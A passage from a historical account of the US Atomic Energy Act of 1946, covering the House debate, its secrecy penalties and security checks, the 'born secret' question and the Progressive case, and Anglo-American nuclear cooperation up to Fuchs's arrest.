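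Knutson was wrong about the ring as a whole. Gordon Lunan, who managed three of its agents, was a Canadian army officer, and the Royal Commission had published its findings about him. Nunn May was a civilian, but the Army had let him into the Chicago laboratory. Neither of the bill's first two defenders, Carl Durham of North Carolina and Melvin Price of Illinois, pointed this out.

Nunn May had pleaded guilty in London eleven weeks earlier, but several opponents spoke as though nobody had stolen anything. Frederick Smith, an Ohio Republican, asked why Congress needed a law at all if the secret was perfectly safe, and Representative May said he would hate to think it was not. Representative May later told Graham Barden of North Carolina that if any of the secrets had leaked, the leak "would have been found out".

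Daniel Reed, a New York Republican, had a better argument for keeping the existing arrangement. He said that a secret was safer when fewer people knew it, and that more people would know it under the bill. May agreed, adding an old joke about never telling a secret to a woman. A new commission would need advisers and staff, but most of the people who knew the important details already worked in the laboratories and plants, and would know them whoever was in charge.

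Other members complained that the United States would be giving its knowledge away. Forest Harness of Indiana claimed that the commission could exchange information with any foreign nation and that Congress could not stop it. Charles Elston of Ohio said the commissioners could hand over industrial secrets and get "nothing but good will" in return. Dewey Short of Missouri asked whether the arrangement was all give and no take. He had also opposed the large loan to Britain that the House had just approved, and he treated the two as part of the same generosity.

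Harness and Elston ignored the requirement for effective safeguards, which Truman, Attlee and King had set in November 1945 and which remains in the final Act's statement of purpose. Britain and Canada had also given much to the United States already. John Robsion of Kentucky seemed to know this, because he asked whether any nation "other than Great Britain or Canada" had yielded its war secrets to the United States. May did not know of any.

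Luce supported the bill "with a very heavy heart". She disliked the government monopoly it created. She asked members to imagine that Americans had discovered electricity in 1776 by electrocuting a regiment of redcoats. She said a frightened Congress might then have put all electrical power under government control, and that by 1946 the country would have been a socialist state. But she thought the atomic bomb was too dangerous to leave in private hands. In her view, the bill's chief merit, and perhaps its only one, was that it let the government protect its monopoly of atomic weapons.

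McMahon's supporters had argued the previous winter for free science and civilian control. Luce agreed that scientists needed civilian management to make progress, but she told the House that, unless the world achieved international control, the purpose of this progress was "bigger and better" bombs. Her statement described the bill as it then stood more accurately than the language about welfare and peace in its opening section.

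### The accusations about Oak Ridge

J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican, made the most hostile speech of the day. He belonged to the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated people it suspected of disloyalty. He called the bill "the creature of impractical idealists" and said that every Communist organisation in the country supported it. He also attacked Newman, Condon and Urey, scientists and lawyers who he said had helped to write it.

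Thomas's evidence against them was thin. He pointed out that Condon had been appointed by Henry Wallace and that the government had stopped Condon from attending a scientific conference in the Soviet Union. He read a letter in which Urey had asked Congress to delete the security penalties from the May-Johnson bill. John Vorys of Ohio then asked him to read on, and the rest of the letter showed that Urey wanted the penalties deleted because he thought the Espionage Act was sufficient.

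Thomas also read out a preliminary report on the scientists at Oak Ridge by Ernie Adamson, the Un-American Activities Committee's chief counsel. Adamson had visited the site in early June with the committee's chairman, John Wood. He reported that two scientific societies there were working for some form of world government, wanted international civilian control of atomic materials, and were waiting for the Army to leave. He said their officers admitted writing to people abroad and intended to continue. According to Adamson, the Army's security officers thought the peace and security of the country were "definitely in danger".

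The report identified no secret that anyone at Oak Ridge had passed on and named no foreign agent. Adamson had not yet received the transcript of his own interviews. His other complaints were that a trade union was recruiting on the site and that a young scientist had called the bomb more powerful politically than physically. The societies' opinions were lawful, and international control was the American government's declared policy. It had presented its own plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Letters to colleagues overseas could have been dangerous, depending on what they contained, but Adamson did not describe any.

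The accusation had nevertheless reached the newspapers before the debate. *Friday, July 12, 1946*, a summary of that day's news, includes the security officers' warning and mentions House Republicans' reaction. The Ottawa case probably made the accusation easier to believe. The Royal Commission had described agents who began in Marxist study groups and ended up working for the GRU, and Adamson presented membership of a scientific society as a comparable warning sign. However, Gouzenko's telegrams proved that Lunan and the others had handed over documents.

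Members could also draw on other cases. George Dondero of Michigan spoke of 151 secret files that left government departments during the war and turned up in what he called a Communist office in New York. He apparently meant the *Amerasia* affair of 1945, in which federal agents found official papers at a small magazine. A representative worried about disloyal civilians could therefore have reached the same conclusion without Gouzenko.

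### The amendments and the conference

The death penalty had support from both parties on the first day of debate. May said that the bill's penalties were heavy, and Knutson asked, "What do you do, shoot him?" May thought the maximum was a $20,000 fine and five years in prison. Barden said that anyone who gave away the bomb's secrets should die instead of paying a fine, and May agreed that giving them away would be treason "in its vilest form". The final Act allowed execution only within narrow limits.

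The vote on sharing industrial information was much closer. According to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946), a dispatch in a New Zealand newspaper, the House voted 99 to 94 on 19 July to remove the Senate's provision for it from the House bill. Elston had argued that the provision amounted to a promise made in advance. More than half the members did not vote.

On 20 July the House passed the amended bill by 265 votes to 79, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A conference committee of senators and representatives then reconciled the House and Senate versions. May submitted its report, *Atomic energy act of 1946, conference report to accompany S. 1717* (1946), on 25 July, and both houses accepted the compromise the next day.

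TIME reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, refused to accept a military commissioner and that the House backed down. Vandenberg had caused an uproar in March by demanding more military influence, so his support for an all-civilian commission was probably hard for May's side to resist. Patterson had also told May's committee that the War Department did not advocate military commissioners. Thomas attributed this to a presidential order in January, but Patterson had said it was because the new bill had a Military Liaison Committee, which the May-Johnson bill had lacked.

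*The Manhattan Project* is misleading about the military and secrecy when it states that the conference removed most of the House's substantive amendments. The conferees dropped only one of the three military changes that Durham had singled out for criticism on 17 July, the one about commissioners. Under the Act, a member of the armed forces must direct the Division of Military Application, and the president may authorise the services to make atomic weapons. The final text also includes the FBI investigations and the death penalty.

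Opponents of the patent section had less success. Fritz Lanham of Texas argued that the section would destroy the incentive to invent and drive inventors to sell their ideas to foreign agents. He proposed to replace it and to make the whole law expire after three years. The final Act forbade patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and it had no expiry date. Truman signed it on 1 August.

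### The ban on exchanging industrial information

Section 10 begins by instructing the new Atomic Energy Commission to control Restricted Data so as to protect "the common defense and security". It then gives the commissioners two principles to follow. They must not exchange information on the industrial use of atomic energy with other nations, but they should permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information at home.

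The ban on exchange was to last until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against destructive use had been established. A joint resolution normally needs the approval of both houses and the president's signature. Even if the United Nations set up an inspectorate and the president was satisfied with it, the ban would therefore remain until Congress passed the resolution.

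The statement of purpose in section 1 still provides for sharing industrial information "on a reciprocal basis" as soon as safeguards can be devised. Section 10 sets nearly the same condition but is worded as a prohibition rather than a promise. In practice, a government that meant to share had to wait for Congress, which could block the exchange by doing nothing.

Section 8 created another exception. If the Senate approved a treaty on atomic energy after the Act became law, or Congress approved some other international agreement on the subject, the treaty or agreement would override any conflicting part of the Act. The senators had used this section to leave room for international control. It did not cover earlier agreements or those that presidents had made on their own authority.

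Suppose a British engineer worked with Americans in New York in 1944 on the gaseous diffusion plant. Two years later, he writes to the commission for details of the plant's porous barriers because he wants to produce enriched uranium for British power stations. He discussed the barriers with his American colleagues during the war, and some of the ideas may have been his own.

The barriers concern the production of fissionable material, so the details are Restricted Data unless the commission has released them. The engineer's purpose is industrial, and Congress has not declared that safeguards exist, so section 10 forbids the exchange. He cannot rely on the Quebec Agreement, because Roosevelt and Churchill signed it before the Act and Congress never approved it. He has seen the data before, but the Act makes no exception for allies or for people who already know a secret.

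The commission could legally declare the barrier details safe to publish, but then anyone could read them, including the Soviet government. Section 10 gave it no equivalent power to release industrial information to Britain alone. If the engineer wanted the barriers for a weapons programme, the ban on industrial exchange arguably would not apply, but the commissioners would still have had to show that helping him was consistent with American defence. The consequences for Britain were serious, though few in Congress knew enough about the wartime agreements to foresee them.

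### What counted as Restricted Data

The final Act kept the Senate committee's definition of Restricted Data, which let the commission release information from the category but not add to it. If a physician discovered a new use for radioactive iodine, for example, the commissioners could not make the discovery Restricted Data merely because they found it embarrassing or valuable.

They could still enlarge the category indirectly, through section 5, which defines fissionable material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material that the commission determines can release substantial energy through a chain reaction. If the commission added a material under section 5, all data on producing it would become secret under section 10. Uranium-233, which Nunn May had given to the GRU, was not on the list. Read literally, the Act made a method of producing uranium-233 Restricted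 Data only when the commission added the isotope, unless the method also concerned weapons, power or one of the listed materials.

The National Patent Council, which represented small manufacturers, had noticed that physicists' discoveries could extend the law without another vote in Congress. In a letter that Lanham read to the House, its president, John Anderson, asked what would happen if somebody proved that copper was fissionable. An entire industry, he wrote, would fall under the control of five presidential appointees. Copper itself was a far-fetched example because its atoms cannot sustain a chain reaction.

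### The penalties

The 1917 Espionage Act remained in force, but section 10 created its own offences. They applied to "whoever, lawfully or unlawfully" had Restricted Data, whether a commissioner, a plant worker or a thief. Guilt depended mainly on the person's state of mind.

| What the person does | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses Restricted Data | Intends to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommends it |
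| Discloses Restricted Data | Intends to give a foreign nation an advantage | 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| Discloses Restricted Data | Has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| Acquires Restricted Data, or tries to | Either of the two intentions above | The same as for disclosure with that intention |
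| Removes, conceals, alters or destroys Restricted Data used in government-supported atomic work | Either of the two intentions above | The same as for disclosure with that intention |

Nunn May said he had acted for the safety of mankind. If a jury had believed him, a court could not have sentenced him to death under this law, even though he had given uranium to the GRU. The jury could still have found that he meant to give the Soviet Union an advantage, and the court could then have sent him to prison for 20 years, twice his London sentence.

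The text covers an advantage to any foreign nation, hostile or friendly. Under a literal reading, the British engineer's letter was an attempt to acquire Restricted Data for the benefit of a foreign country. No sensible prosecutor would have charged him for sending an open request, and the Act required the Attorney General to approve every prosecution. But an American colleague who quietly sent him the drawings would have been in real danger of prosecution.

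The penalties did not fully answer Patterson's February complaint that the Espionage Act was useless against people who talked without meaning harm. A chemist who carelessly told university colleagues about an Oak Ridge process would have broken these provisions only if he had reason to believe the information would be used against the United States or for another country. Reason to believe was easier to prove than intent, but requiring it still protected many of the scientists whose talk had annoyed Groves.

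### The personnel checks

Section 10 also required investigations of people who wanted access to secrets. Before a company or university could receive a research arrangement, a production contract or certain licences, it had to promise in writing to keep Restricted Data from any individual until the FBI had reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had decided that giving him access would not endanger the country. The FBI also had to investigate the commission's own employees before they started work, except in an emergency.

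The FBI thus collected the evidence, and the commissioners decided at least who would have access. The word "associations" was broad. Adamson's report had treated membership of a society that supported international control as grounds for suspicion, and an investigator who shared his views could fill a file with similar facts. The Act did not specify which associations should count against a scientist, or give him a right to see the report and answer it.

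Everyone who had worked with Restricted Data for the Manhattan Project could keep their access while the FBI investigated them. Without this exception the laboratories would have had to close. The exception also meant relying for a time on wartime clearances, which Nunn May and Fuchs had both obtained because the British government vouched for them. An FBI check might have caught an agent with an open Communist past in the United States, but it would have been much less useful against a foreign scientist whose past was recorded in another government's files.

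### What scientists could still publish

Much scientific work fell outside section 10. A physicist could publish work on cosmic rays or the structure of light atoms, as long as it did not concern weapons, fissionable material or power. A doctor could describe treating patients with radioactive isotopes. The Act directed the commission to distribute these by-products of its reactors for research and medicine, and called for research on protecting workers' health.

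The law distinguished fissionable material from its ores, so a geologist could write about uranium deposits without disclosing how to produce plutonium. Section 3 prohibited the commission from including any term in its research contracts that prevented researchers from sharing scientific or technical information, except where the law already forbade them to share it. A university could therefore accept the commission's money for unrestricted work and remain free to publish the results.

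The hard cases were in nuclear physics, where a measurement of uranium's basic properties could also help a reactor designer. Under the second principle of section 10, the commissioners were to encourage "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", and they could do so by releasing such measurements in large batches. Until they did, the cautious course for a physicist was to withhold his results.

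### The private calculation and the born secret reading

Suppose an American physicist has never worked for the government or seen a secret paper. In 1947 he uses published measurements to calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs. He gets the right answer, which the Smyth Report left out.

Under the born secret reading, his result is Restricted Data as soon as he writes it down. He has not yet committed a crime, since section 6 expressly leaves people free to do research on weapons and section 10 does not punish having an idea. He could be committing one if he tells someone the result.

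He probably has no reason to believe that showing the calculation to an American colleague he trusts will help another country. But if he sends it to a journal, he knows that foreign physicists will read it, and a prosecutor could argue that this gives him reason to believe a foreign government will use it. His lawyer could reply that the Act's wording is "will be utilized", not "might be", and that the Soviet Union may already know the answer. He could ask the commission to release the result, but if it refused, he could infer that the result was probably right.

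Other parts of the Act make it harder to argue that Congress had only government secrets in mind. Section 11 requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in atomic weapons to send the commission a full description, usually within 60 days. Section 10 allows the commission to inspect atomic energy studies and demand reports on them. Wellerstein may be right that the senators gave little thought to private discoveries when they defined Restricted Data. But Congress plainly expected private people to make some, and the reporting rule would have made little sense if the government had no interest in their work.

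The counter-argument is that a duty to report a discovery is different from a ban on discussing it. Congress put the duty to report in the section on patents, where it could have applied only to patentable inventions and not to theoretical calculations. Section 10 did not mention private research. The Attorney General suggested in 1947 that Congress address the matter explicitly, but it did not. Courts usually expect a criminal law to be clear about whom it covers, and this one did not make clear whether it covered a physicist doing private research.

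There is also a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment protects speech. Silencing a citizen who has worked something out for himself is harder to justify than punishing an official for betraying information that the government entrusted to him. A person who has signed no secrecy agreement also has no list of what is secret, because such a list would reveal the secrets.

One argument for the born secret reading is that a workable bomb design is equally dangerous whoever draws it. Another is that if private work were exempt, a government scientist could pass a secret to a friend, who would claim to have derived it from textbooks. Both arguments are strongest for precise designs, but the definition did not distinguish a blueprint from a rough idea that any good physicist could work out.

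### The *Progressive* case

The government tested its powers in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. By then Congress had replaced the 1946 law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which kept the category of Restricted Data. The magazine had asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to investigate secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. Morland, a former air force pilot, had taken only a few undergraduate science courses.

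*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how he spent six months reading, interviewing officials, and visiting weapons plants and museums. He then wrote an article outlining how a hydrogen bomb works. Such a bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms, and the method of connecting the two was among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

DeVolpi, Marsh and their two co-authors were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who reviewed a draft for the magazine in February 1979. They later helped the defence, so they were not neutral. They found serious technical errors and some plausible ideas that were new to them. They thought a competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas. The draft contained none of the sizes, proportions or precise shapes that a builder would need, and a country starting from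 it would have had to spend billions of dollars.

George Stanford, one of the four, feared that the article would remove some of the hydrogen bomb's mystique and encourage a country to begin research it would otherwise have left alone. Sam Day, the managing editor, replied that mystique did not deter a government with the money and industry to build the bomb, and that its real effect was to keep the American public out of the debate. They disagreed about whether a rough sketch would matter to a country that had not yet decided to try, and neither could prove his point.

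Another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the editors not to publish and, when they refused, sent the draft to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's weapons work. The editors then submitted the final version themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials objected that the text contained secret data.

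The government went to court on 8 March 1979 and obtained a temporary order against publication the next day. Judge Robert Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction later that month, accepting that publication could cause grave and irreparable harm. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, the resulting half-year delay was the longest any American court had imposed before publication.

Morland differed somewhat from the solitary physicist in the born secret problem because he had questioned officials and toured their factories. The government could therefore argue that he had assembled his article partly from things they let slip. But he had no security clearance and had stolen nothing, and his case showed that the government was willing to enforce the Restricted Data rules against a private writer who had never promised to keep its secrets.

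In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's work secret from the moment he produces it.

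## Nuclear cooperation with Britain, Canada and the United Nations, 1946 to 1958

Britain had trouble getting American atomic information well before the Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, turned an administrative refusal into a legal one. In June 1946 Attlee complained to Truman that American officials had cut off the supply when the war ended and had said it would not resume until the governments made new arrangements. The memorandum that Truman, Attlee and King signed on 16 November 1945 promised "full and effective cooperation" but did not restart the supply.

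### The deadlock of early 1946

The Combined Policy Committee, which had supervised the wartime exchange, spent the winter trying to replace the Quebec Agreement. According to Arneson's later State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the American draft provided for full cooperation. The committee's American members then raised Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires member states to register their treaties. They feared that a new atomic agreement with Britain, if it became public, would affect the coming negotiations on international control.

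During these talks the British government announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The Americans began to ask whether they should help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack. In April the British suggested avoiding a treaty by recording the arrangement in the committee's minutes. The American members, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the Quebec Agreement and that they would have to report it. By 15 April the committee was deadlocked.

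The committee had also met on the afternoon of 15 February, a date given in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a collection of diplomatic papers. The Canadian police had detained their suspects hours earlier. Arneson's account of the American objections does not mention spies, although American officials may have had Nunn May in mind without writing it down. But they had cut off the information at the end of the war, when they could have known little or nothing about him.

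Attlee appealed to Truman directly on 16 April. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, Truman describes the exchange that followed. Attlee argued that "full and effective cooperation" had to mean at least a full interchange of information and a fair division of materials. Britain had let the Americans build the large plants as part of a wartime division of labour, so the engineering knowledge had accumulated in the United States.

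Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war. Nobody had told him that the November memorandum would create such an obligation, and if they had, he "would not have signed". He also did not want people to say that, the morning after calling for international control, he had agreed to help another country build an atomic plant.

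In a long reply on 7 June, Attlee said that British scientists had been among the first to explore the bomb. He said they had then helped the American project "in the confident belief" that they could use its findings, while Britain concentrated on radar and jet propulsion. He saw no conflict between cooperation and international control, since the three governments could go on working together until a wider system replaced their own. He asked for full information "with all proper precautions" for security, which may have been a reference to Nunn May, whom a London judge had sentenced five weeks earlier.

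Truman's case was fairly strong under the Quebec Agreement, which had left the exchange of information on large plants to special arrangements. It was weaker under the Hyde Park note of 1944, in which Roosevelt had promised full collaboration after Japan's defeat, for both military and commercial purposes. Truman never answered Attlee's June message, and later explained that he could not state a policy until Congress had acted.

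Canada did not take Britain's side. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Acheson (1946) reported that Attlee had urged King to take a strong position on the meaning of the November memorandum, and that King had declined. A Canadian diplomat wrote that his country had always given the Americans full information, and that an American official was permanently stationed at Chalk River. Canada had no weapons programme, so it needed less from Washington. Although the spy ring had operated in Canada, the quarrel over information was mainly between the United States and Britain.

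The partnership survived in uranium buying because the United States needed the ore. In July 1946 the three governments, which bought uranium through a joint agency, agreed to divide new ore equally between Britain and the United States. Most of it came from the Belgian Congo. Britain had no large reactors yet, so ore piled up there while the American plants ran short. Attlee had complained that the Americans cooperated readily over ore but reluctantly over information, and the growing stockpile soon gave Britain some leverage to press that complaint.

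### Britain's decision to build its own bomb

In January 1947 Attlee and a few senior ministers secretly decided that Britain would make atomic weapons. The American cut-off contributed to this decision, but Britain had already begun moving towards a bomb. It had announced its plutonium reactors before Congress passed the Act, and Arneson writes that it wanted the plutonium for research and for eventual industrial or military use.

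According to Truman, Attlee's government argued in the spring of 1946 that, until United Nations control worked, the United States should either make atomic weapons available to Britain or supply the data Britain needed to start its own production. When Washington refused both requests, Britain could only build a bomb without help or do without one.

National pride mattered too. Michael Perrin, an official at a ministerial meeting in October 1946, recalled Bevin saying that he did not want an American to talk to any future foreign secretary as Byrnes had just talked to him. Ministers also doubted that the United States would always defend Europe. A more generous Congress would not have removed either concern, but it might have made a joint programme attractive enough for Britain to postpone its own.

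The cut-off made Britain's work slower and more expensive. According to the Department of Energy's *Research*, part of an official history by Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, the British diplomat Roger Makins called on the five members of the new Atomic Energy Commission on 29 January 1947. They told him unanimously that the Act forbade them to continue the wartime partnership. Makins then told Acheson that Britain could manage without American data, but that having it would save time, money and effort on problems the Americans had already solved.

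Makins suggested two ways round the law. The Americans could hand over what the partners had developed before the Act, or they could treat information on the bomb as part of the existing exchange of defence secrets. Acheson refused both. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff meanwhile objected to any atomic plants in Britain, because an enemy could reach them more easily than plants in North America. This objection did not depend on doubts about the loyalty of British scientists.

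### The plans for United Nations control

The American government was also working on a plan to share control of atomic energy with the Soviet Union. In January 1946 Byrnes had appointed a committee under Acheson to prepare a policy for the United Nations. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote most of what became the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department published in late March. Oppenheimer influenced the report's ideas more than any other consultant.

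The consultants thought that inspections alone would not be enough if each country ran its own uranium plants, because a government could divert material in small amounts and the plants' managers might hide this from inspectors. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage everything dangerous, including uranium mines, separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with isotopes. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize one of the authority's plants, which would give other countries some warning.

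The United States would release information in stages as the authority took over and keep its bombs until a late stage. Attlee told the House of Commons on 8 April that he would not comment before the United Nations discussions, according to Hansard (1946), the British parliamentary record. He did put the report on sale. He privately told other Commonwealth leaders that he was "inclined to be sceptical" about control by international inspectors, according to DFAT's *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*, an Australian government record.

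Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal on 14 June. According to Brown, Baruch's version kept the central idea of international control over dangerous activities, from mining uranium to separating bomb material. Baruch added that the United Nations must punish violators and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. Lilienthal doubted that the veto provision was worth much, but Baruch insisted on it.

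Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. Governments would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out enforcement later. The great powers would keep their veto. The Americans would have had to give up their bombs before knowing whether inspection worked. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs.

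Ten countries supported the American approach in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko said the following March that the Soviet Union accepted effective inspection, but that the majority's plan meant intolerable meddling in countries' internal affairs. In June 1947 he proposed an international commission with access to national plants, though subject to the veto and only after a ban on weapons. An Australian delegate remarked that the proposal might have seemed hopeful a year earlier. In May 1948 the United Nations commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

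There is no clear evidence that the Ottawa spy case shaped either position. The Department of Energy's account attributes the failure to the veto, the growing quarrel over Europe, and the dispute over whether the ban or the controls should come first. It does not mention Gouzenko, but this omission is weak evidence about the origins of the American plan because the account takes up the negotiations only towards the end of 1946.

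The timing of the Acheson-Lilienthal report is weak evidence against a strong influence from the spy case. The consultants wrote it while newspapers were full of the spy story, and they still proposed to release American information in stages. Groves, who was writing to Hickenlooper about Nunn May at about the same time, sat on Acheson's committee, which passed the report on to Byrnes. The insistence on safeguards before disclosure also went back to the declaration of November 1945, although its three signatories already knew about the spies.

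Soviet spying, as distinct from the scandal, could have made the American offer less attractive in Moscow. It is reasonable to infer that a government already receiving secret reports from Los Alamos had less to gain from a gradual release of scientific information. But Soviet leaders had a simpler reason to reject Baruch's plan, which would have stopped them from building their own bomb.

### What the senators did not know

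On 12 March 1947, when Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey, the leading senators on atomic energy still had not heard of the Quebec Agreement. Lilienthal, now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought this dangerous. The Act required the commission to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fully informed. He had asked the State Department in December to explain the wartime agreements to the committee, but the department had done nothing.

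At a secret briefing on 5 May, the committee learned that Britain was receiving half of the Congo ore. Tom Connally was astonished to hear that the British also knew how to make the bomb. A week later Acheson told the members that Roosevelt had promised Churchill not to use the bomb without British consent. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were outraged, and both suggested that Britain should give up its ore in return for American financial help.

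Their anger bears on a much-repeated story that McMahon would never have sponsored the Act had he known what Roosevelt had promised. The best source for the story is Churchill's speech in the House of Commons on 5 April 1954, in Hansard (1954). Churchill said that he had shown McMahon the agreement on a visit to the United States, and that McMahon immediately told him "there would have been no MacMahon Act" if the senators had known of it. On 14 April, also according to Hansard, Churchill said the meeting took place at the British Embassy on 8 January 1952.

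McMahon had died in July 1952 and could not confirm it. Churchill also had a political reason to bring it up: Labour members were attacking him for failing to get information about the American hydrogen bomb tests, and he wanted to show that Attlee's government had lost the rights he had won at Quebec. Attlee interrupted repeatedly to say that he had abandoned nothing. "How could I know?" he asked. He had assumed that Truman's officials would tell their own senators about the agreement.

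Churchill supported the story by citing a public statement in which McMahon regretted that nobody had told him about the wartime agreements "at the time we framed the law in 1946". Churchill linked the statement to Britain's successful atomic test, but McMahon died before that test took place in October 1952. McMahon referred to the test as still to come, so he probably spoke after Britain announced its plans in February 1952. He said only that Congress might now rethink cooperation with Britain, which is much weaker than saying there would have been no Act.

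Churchill may well have reported the private remark accurately, since McMahon also said in public that information had been kept from him. But McMahon belonged to the committee that Acheson had briefed in 1947, so he had probably known about the agreement for nearly five years when Churchill showed it to him. When a partnership was proposed in the summer of 1949, he first responded that the British should stop making bomb material altogether. His generous remarks to an old ally at an embassy are therefore weak evidence of how he would have voted in 1946.

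The other senators' reactions are better evidence. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper wanted to get rid of the agreement when they learned of it. If they had known about it in the spring of 1946, they might have written an exception for Britain into section 10, but they might also have demanded that Truman cancel the agreement before they passed the bill. An exception would not have guaranteed cooperation, since Truman was already refusing Attlee's request before any law required him to.

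### The understanding of January 1948

By the summer of 1947 American officials had strong reasons to bargain. The United Nations talks were making no progress, and George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, recommended a return to close relations with Britain and Canada. The commission's staff had also calculated that the American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity without the ore going to Britain and the stocks already there.

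The Act remained an obstacle to sharing information with Britain. Herbert Marks, the commission's lawyer, suggested relying on section 10's standard of "common defense and security". If the armed services judged that giving Britain certain information would strengthen American defence, the commission could argue that the exchange served the Act's purpose. In December 1947 the Joint Committee accepted that negotiators could discuss information on that basis.

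On 7 January 1948 the three governments approved what the Americans called a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement. Edmund Gullion, the American diplomat who proposed the name, privately thought it apt because people usually applied it to adversaries who had to get along. Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. The United States received all the Congo's ore for 1948 and 1949 and could draw on the British stockpile if it needed more. In return, it agreed to exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety, the chemistry of extraction, and the design of power reactors that used natural uranium.

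The negotiators put the documents in the Combined Policy Committee's minutes to avoid registering them with the United Nations. The Americans had rejected almost the same approach in April 1946, but by now they had lost faith in international control and needed the ore.

Two Soviet agents took part in this revival without the Americans suspecting them. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who fled to Moscow in 1951, helped draft the principles of cooperation. Fuchs came to Washington in November 1947 with the British delegation to a conference about which atomic secrets the three countries could release.

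The new exchange ran into trouble within months, for reasons unrelated to espionage. In the spring of 1948 the commission sent three reactor experts to Britain, where they learned that the British were designing their reactors mainly to produce plutonium. This alarmed Lewis Strauss, the commissioner most suspicious of cooperation. His colleagues pointed out that Maclean had officially told the State Department about the British weapons programme in March, and that every reactor using natural uranium makes plutonium.

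That August Strauss found that a commission official had authorised Cyril Smith, a British-born metallurgist who advised the commission, to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. Strauss telephoned Hickenlooper, who went to the Pentagon with Vandenberg to protest. Smith was touring Scotland and the Lake District with his family, so the commission's acting chairman sent urgent messages to the home of Smith's sister near Birmingham and reached him before the visit to Harwell. Smith had disclosed nothing about plutonium, but the episode badly damaged the Joint Committee's trust in the exchange.

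Fuchs was working at Harwell that September, when the British asked the Americans for information on weapons. An American defence official told the head of the British scientific mission that some people feared the information might reach Moscow. The British representative indignantly rejected the suggestion, saying that Britain had more than once invited the Americans to review its security precautions and that they had not yet come.

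### The 1949 talks and Fuchs's arrest

In January 1949 American officials and scientists met at Princeton, with Oppenheimer as host, to consider a fuller partnership with Britain and Canada. Nobody there wanted to keep the 1948 arrangement or to try to stop the British programme. They favoured a complete exchange of information, including on weapons, if the three countries placed their plants where they would be safest in a war, which in practice meant building most of them in North America. Truman approved a policy along these lines that spring.

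Truman presented the proposal to congressional leaders at Blair House, his temporary home, on the evening of 14 July. Vandenberg thought it amounted to bailing out the British yet again. Acheson, Lilienthal and General Dwight Eisenhower told him that the British already knew how to make a bomb, but he was unconvinced. He asked whether the United States could make all the weapons and set some aside for Britain. McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, doubted that the plan was legal. At a committee hearing six days later, members asked so many hostile questions that Acheson could not finish reading out the policy.

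In September American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Lilienthal thought the test had destroyed the case for using secrecy to protect the American lead. The Joint Committee was friendlier when Acheson returned in October, partly because of the test and partly because he was now consulting its members.

The difficult question was how much of its own programme Britain would give up. When the negotiators met again on 28 November, the British asked for a small but complete programme, with some bombs in British hands. On 2 December the Americans offered a complete exchange of information if Britain would limit its production plants and send them plutonium in return for finished weapons. In the written proposal, which the State Department later published, they admitted that their principles would "necessarily curtail the weapons effort" in Britain.

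On 29 December the British moved a long way towards the American position. They accepted a limit of two production reactors and a small diffusion plant, agreed to combine their weapons work with the American programme, and were willing to exchange plutonium for a limited number of bombs stored in Britain. They still wanted to be free to expand later. Lilienthal and the other commissioners disliked the offer. However, two State Department officials who reviewed it on 18 January 1950 thought only two major problems remained, and that the points about storage and duration were negotiable.

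On 2 February Strauss told the other commissioners that Fuchs had confessed to spying. McMahon called the Joint Committee together the next morning and said they were apparently "in a hell of a mess". Lilienthal warned its members against a witch-hunt, and they took the news calmly. But Fuchs had worked on weapons at Los Alamos and held a senior post at Harwell, and the plan under discussion would have opened every part of the American programme to British scientists.

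The Department of Energy's historians conclude that the news about Fuchs ended hopes for a closely integrated programme, though they add that its chances were already doubtful. That seems fair, because Congress would still have had to accept the bargain that the negotiators had nearly reached, and several of its most important members had spent two years resisting much smaller exchanges. Fuchs's arrest gave them an argument that the administration could not easily answer.

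The Fuchs case is a clearer example of espionage interrupting cooperation than the Gouzenko case. In February 1950 the two governments were still exchanging proposals and their differences were narrowing, whereas in February 1946 they were already drifting towards deadlock over the United Nations and the location of plants.

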